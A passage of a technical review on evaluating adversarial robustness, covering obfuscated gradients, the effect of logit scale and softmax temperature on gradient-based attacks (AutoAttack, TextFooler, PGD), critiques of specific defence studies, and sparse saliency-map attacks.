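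"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients. "Shattered" gradients are missing or wrong because a step has no derivative or causes numerical problems. "Stochastic" gradients vary because the defence uses random numbers. "Vanishing or exploding" gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. The zero derivatives of a distilled network fit best under "shattered" rather than "vanishing", because they come from rounding.

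Athalye and colleagues attack defences with shattered gradients by running the network as usual but replacing any step that lacks a useful derivative with a smooth approximation when they calculate the derivatives. One such defence converted each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Without additional training on adversarial examples, it kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' own attack, which could shift each colour value by up to 0.031. When the attack used a smooth approximation of the conversion, accuracy fell to 0%. The repaired saliency-map attack similarly calculates derivatives from a softer softmax, then uses the altered image against the original network.

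Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

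Distilled networks show at least two of these signs. Attacks built on a substitute model succeeded where the same attack run directly on the distilled network failed. Wiyatno and Xu's probability version reached its target on only 0.1% of MNIST images, even with no limit on the number of changes.

One of the two defences without obfuscated gradients trained the network on adversarial examples generated throughout training. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims.

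### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

By 2020, researchers usually tested defences with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes many small steps that increase the network's error, and after each step it moves the image back within the allowed distance of the original. Most implementations use cross-entropy as the error, −log F_y for the correct class y, whose derivatives vanish when the network is very confident.

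Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced it with a ratio of gaps between logits:

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack is designed to increase this value, which becomes positive once another class has a larger logit than the correct one. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the value, because the factor cancels. In the three-class example with logits of 4, 2 and −6, the value is −2/10, or −0.2. With logits of 400, 200 and −600, it is −200/1,000, again −0.2. Its derivatives with respect to the pixels are also the same in both cases.

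Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are improved forms of PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio loss. The other two are existing attacks, including Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

A published CIFAR-10 defence shows how much the choice of error can matter. Its network classified 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly, and the attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.031.

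| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 79.67% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% |
| PGD with the targeted ratio | 41.16% |
| AutoAttack (all four attacks) | 40.22% |

Nearly every derivative of the cross-entropy was zero, but the same kind of attack became effective when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. The defence's developers had avoided this problem, as they had reported an accuracy of 43.17%. Yu and colleagues saw a large effect from rescaling on only one network, which had very similar figures and may have been the same one.

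PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit margin also reduced the accuracy to about 40%, so scale invariance wasn't essential in this case. Croce and Hein preferred the ratio because it was more reliable across many networks, where the margin was up to 21 percentage points worse and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the developers' reported figures on all but one of 49 networks without a random component, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. Not all of these gaps came from large logits, since attacks also failed because of poor step sizes and other forms of masking.

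### Overconfident text classifiers, 2024

The same problem appeared in language processing. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) lowered the temperature of a trained network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%. They then attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words, guided by the network's probabilities.

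Accuracy under attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, although the network's answer to every possible review was unchanged. To remove this illusory gain, Raina and colleagues fitted a new temperature on ordinary reviews, as in temperature scaling, and ran the attack on the recalibrated network. They then gave the altered reviews to the original, overconfident network, and its accuracy was again 17.82%.

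Developers can also create this illusion of robustness by accident. Some training methods rescale each gradient to a standard length, and Raina and colleagues found that this made their networks' predictions extremely confident.

| Network | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, temperature lowered afterwards | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 47.22% | 18.79% |
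| A published form of adversarial training that rescales gradients | 56.54% | 18.36% |

The last network came from a method meant to increase robustness, but after recalibration it did hardly better against TextFooler attacks than an ordinary network.

Very low confidence can hinder attacks too. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy under an attack that misspells words rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Rounding is a likely cause. With two classes, the probability always increases with the gap between the logits, so in exact arithmetic an attack that ranks possible changes by probability would rank them the same way at any temperature. But 32-bit numbers include only about a dozen values between 0.5 and 0.5000007. Fitting a temperature on ordinary reviews did not help the attack on this network, but searching directly for the temperature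 at which the attack worked best lowered accuracy to 21.98%.

Raina and colleagues then tested a high temperature during training, without distillation. They trained a network at T = 200 and recalibrated it before attacking it, which removes the effect of large logits. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for a network trained the same way at T = 1. Gains under three other attacks ranged from about 3 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

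This is better evidence for a high training temperature than the original distillation experiments, because the attack had usable probabilities. But the improvement is much smaller than the illusory one, and the network still misclassified nearly three quarters of the reviews under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature helps by pushing the logits further apart, so that an attack has to change them more. This can't be the whole reason, since multiplying any network's logits by 200 would also push them apart without making it more robust. If the gain is real, it must come from other changes in the weights.

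### A 2025 study without that control

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) reported far larger gains for image classifiers. They trained networks at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked all of them at T = 1. They used 20-step PGD with cross-entropy loss and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, both limited to shifts of 8/255. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet50, a common 50-layer network that they trained from scratch.

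| Training temperature | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD | Under Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At T = 100, PGD lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Xuan and colleagues also found that the logits barely changed during the attack. They count this as robustness, but zero derivatives would produce the same result, because the attack would have no direction to follow. The jump between T = 10 and T = 30 fits this explanation, because derivatives vanish quite suddenly once the gaps between logits are large enough.

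The study does not control for the size of the logits. Xuan and colleagues write that attacking at T = 1 leaves the attack's gradients at full strength. A network trained at T = 100 is more likely to give weak gradients, because its enlarged logits enter the softmax undivided. Dividing the logits by the training temperature during the attack would have tested this.

The results of Carlini and Wagner's attack are also hard to interpret because it missed many adversarial examples even on the undefended T = 1 network. It left that network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD fooled it on every image. The increase to 37.32% could therefore mean that the network became more robust or that the attack became less effective.

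Xuan and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They found that training at a high temperature leaves an image's internal representation about equally far from all the wrong classes, so a non-targeted attack has no obvious class to aim for. They acknowledge that the derivatives are also small and that the networks do not withstand targeted attacks. They set aside Croce and Hein's ratio because it uses the strongest wrong class as its target. But Carlini and Wagner had pointed out that a network that fails against targeted attacks cannot be robust to non-targeted ones.

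They say they discovered the benefit "for the first time" and do not cite Papernot and colleagues' paper on defensive distillation. They do cite Carlini and Wagner's paper and Croce and Hein's, both of which explain how large logits make derivatives vanish.

They also found that raising the training temperature from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-100 increased accuracy from 74.58% to 78.21% on ordinary images and from 46.47% to 50.67% on images with noise, blur and similar damage. None of these images came from an attack, so vanishing derivatives cannot explain the gains. Changing the training temperature can evidently improve the weights, but higher accuracy on damaged images doesn't show that a network resists deliberate attacks.

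In a preliminary test, Xuan and colleagues combined a high temperature with adversarial training, using the high temperature only for the ordinary images and T = 1 for the adversarial ones. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70. Training on the adversarial images at T = 1 may have limited the size of the logits, which makes the gain more plausible. However, they did not run AutoAttack, and Croce and Hein found several adversarially trained networks on which PGD with cross-entropy overstated the accuracy by more than 6.5 percentage points.

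### Improved saliency maps and newer sparse attacks

The 2020 version of AutoAttack tests only changes limited by the L2 or L-infinity norm. A network could do well on it and still be vulnerable to changes in a few pixels, so research on sparse attacks, which limit the number of changed features, continued separately.

Combey and colleagues compared their two improved saliency-map rules, "weighted" and "Taylor", with Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. The Taylor rule also accounts for how much a pixel's value can still increase. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the L0 attack succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed 25 features on average. The Taylor rule had succeeded in 96.96% of attempts on a larger set of images, with an average of 37.5 changes. But the L0 attack took more than an hour and a half to alter one image to match each of the nine wrong classes, while the new rules took 100 seconds.

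They also ran non-targeted attacks on a network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The "maximal" attacks in the table follow Wiyatno and Xu's variant of that name.

| Attack | Success | Average changes | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, original rule | 91.35% | 20.7 | 60 minutes |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.6 | 13 minutes |
| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.9 | 11 minutes |
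| Maximal, original rule | 98.44% | 19.0 | 125 minutes |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.5 | 105 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.6 | 72 hours |

The weighted maximal attack succeeded slightly more often than the L0 attack and was about 40 times faster, but it made two more changes per image. The non-targeted weighted attack's speed advantage over the original rule is probably smaller than the table suggests. It ran nearly five times as fast, but it changed only 15% fewer features and does almost the same computation at each step. Differences in the code could explain much of the gap.

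Combey and colleagues tested transfer on the same traffic signs by making adversarial examples on a substitute network and submitting them to the target. For the original non-targeted rule, examples made with probabilities transferred more often than those made with logits at every size of change tested. With 1% of the features changed, the transfer rates were 48.1% for probabilities and 43.0% for logits. With 5% changed, they were 76.3% and 71.9%. For the Taylor rule, the logit version was slightly ahead at the two largest sizes, so neither version is better for every rule, even on undefended networks.

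Newer attacks are designed to combine the speed of a simple search with the precision of optimisation. *σ-zero* (Cinà and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number of changed features with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can be used on it. For example, if δ is the change to a feature, δ²/(δ² + 0.001) is 0 for an unchanged feature and 0.996 for a change of 0.5. The sum of these values over all features is roughly the number of changed features, and it has a derivative everywhere. The attack also adjusts the balance between fooling the network and changing few features as it runs.

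Cinà and colleagues report that the attack beat all competing sparse attacks on success rate, number of changes and efficiency in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The pair search of the original saliency-map attack had been too slow for ImageNet. A modern optimisation attack is therefore a better choice than any greedy saliency map for measuring how few pixels an attacker needs to change.

### Uses outside image recognition

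The saliency-map attack remained popular partly because it is easy to understand and quick on small inputs. In 2020, Combey and colleagues wrote that it was widely used in cybersecurity, including in network intrusion detection. In 2022, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* listed it among the most widely recognised and used attacks.

Security data often suits the attack better than photographs do. A network traffic record with 100 features has only 4,950 feature pairs, compared with about 307,000 pixel pairs for an MNIST image. Many detectors also have just two classes, harmless and malicious. The logit version gives equal weight to irrelevant classes, but this doesn't matter for these detectors because there is only one other class. The probability version still fails if the logits are too large. Croce and Hein's ratio cannot be used on two-class detectors because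 it requires a third logit.

A test of distillation on a malware or intrusion detector is hard to interpret if the researchers do not state which version of the attack they used, because a low success rate with the version that uses probabilities could come from rounding alone. Researchers can check for this by dividing the logits by the training temperature and repeating the attack.
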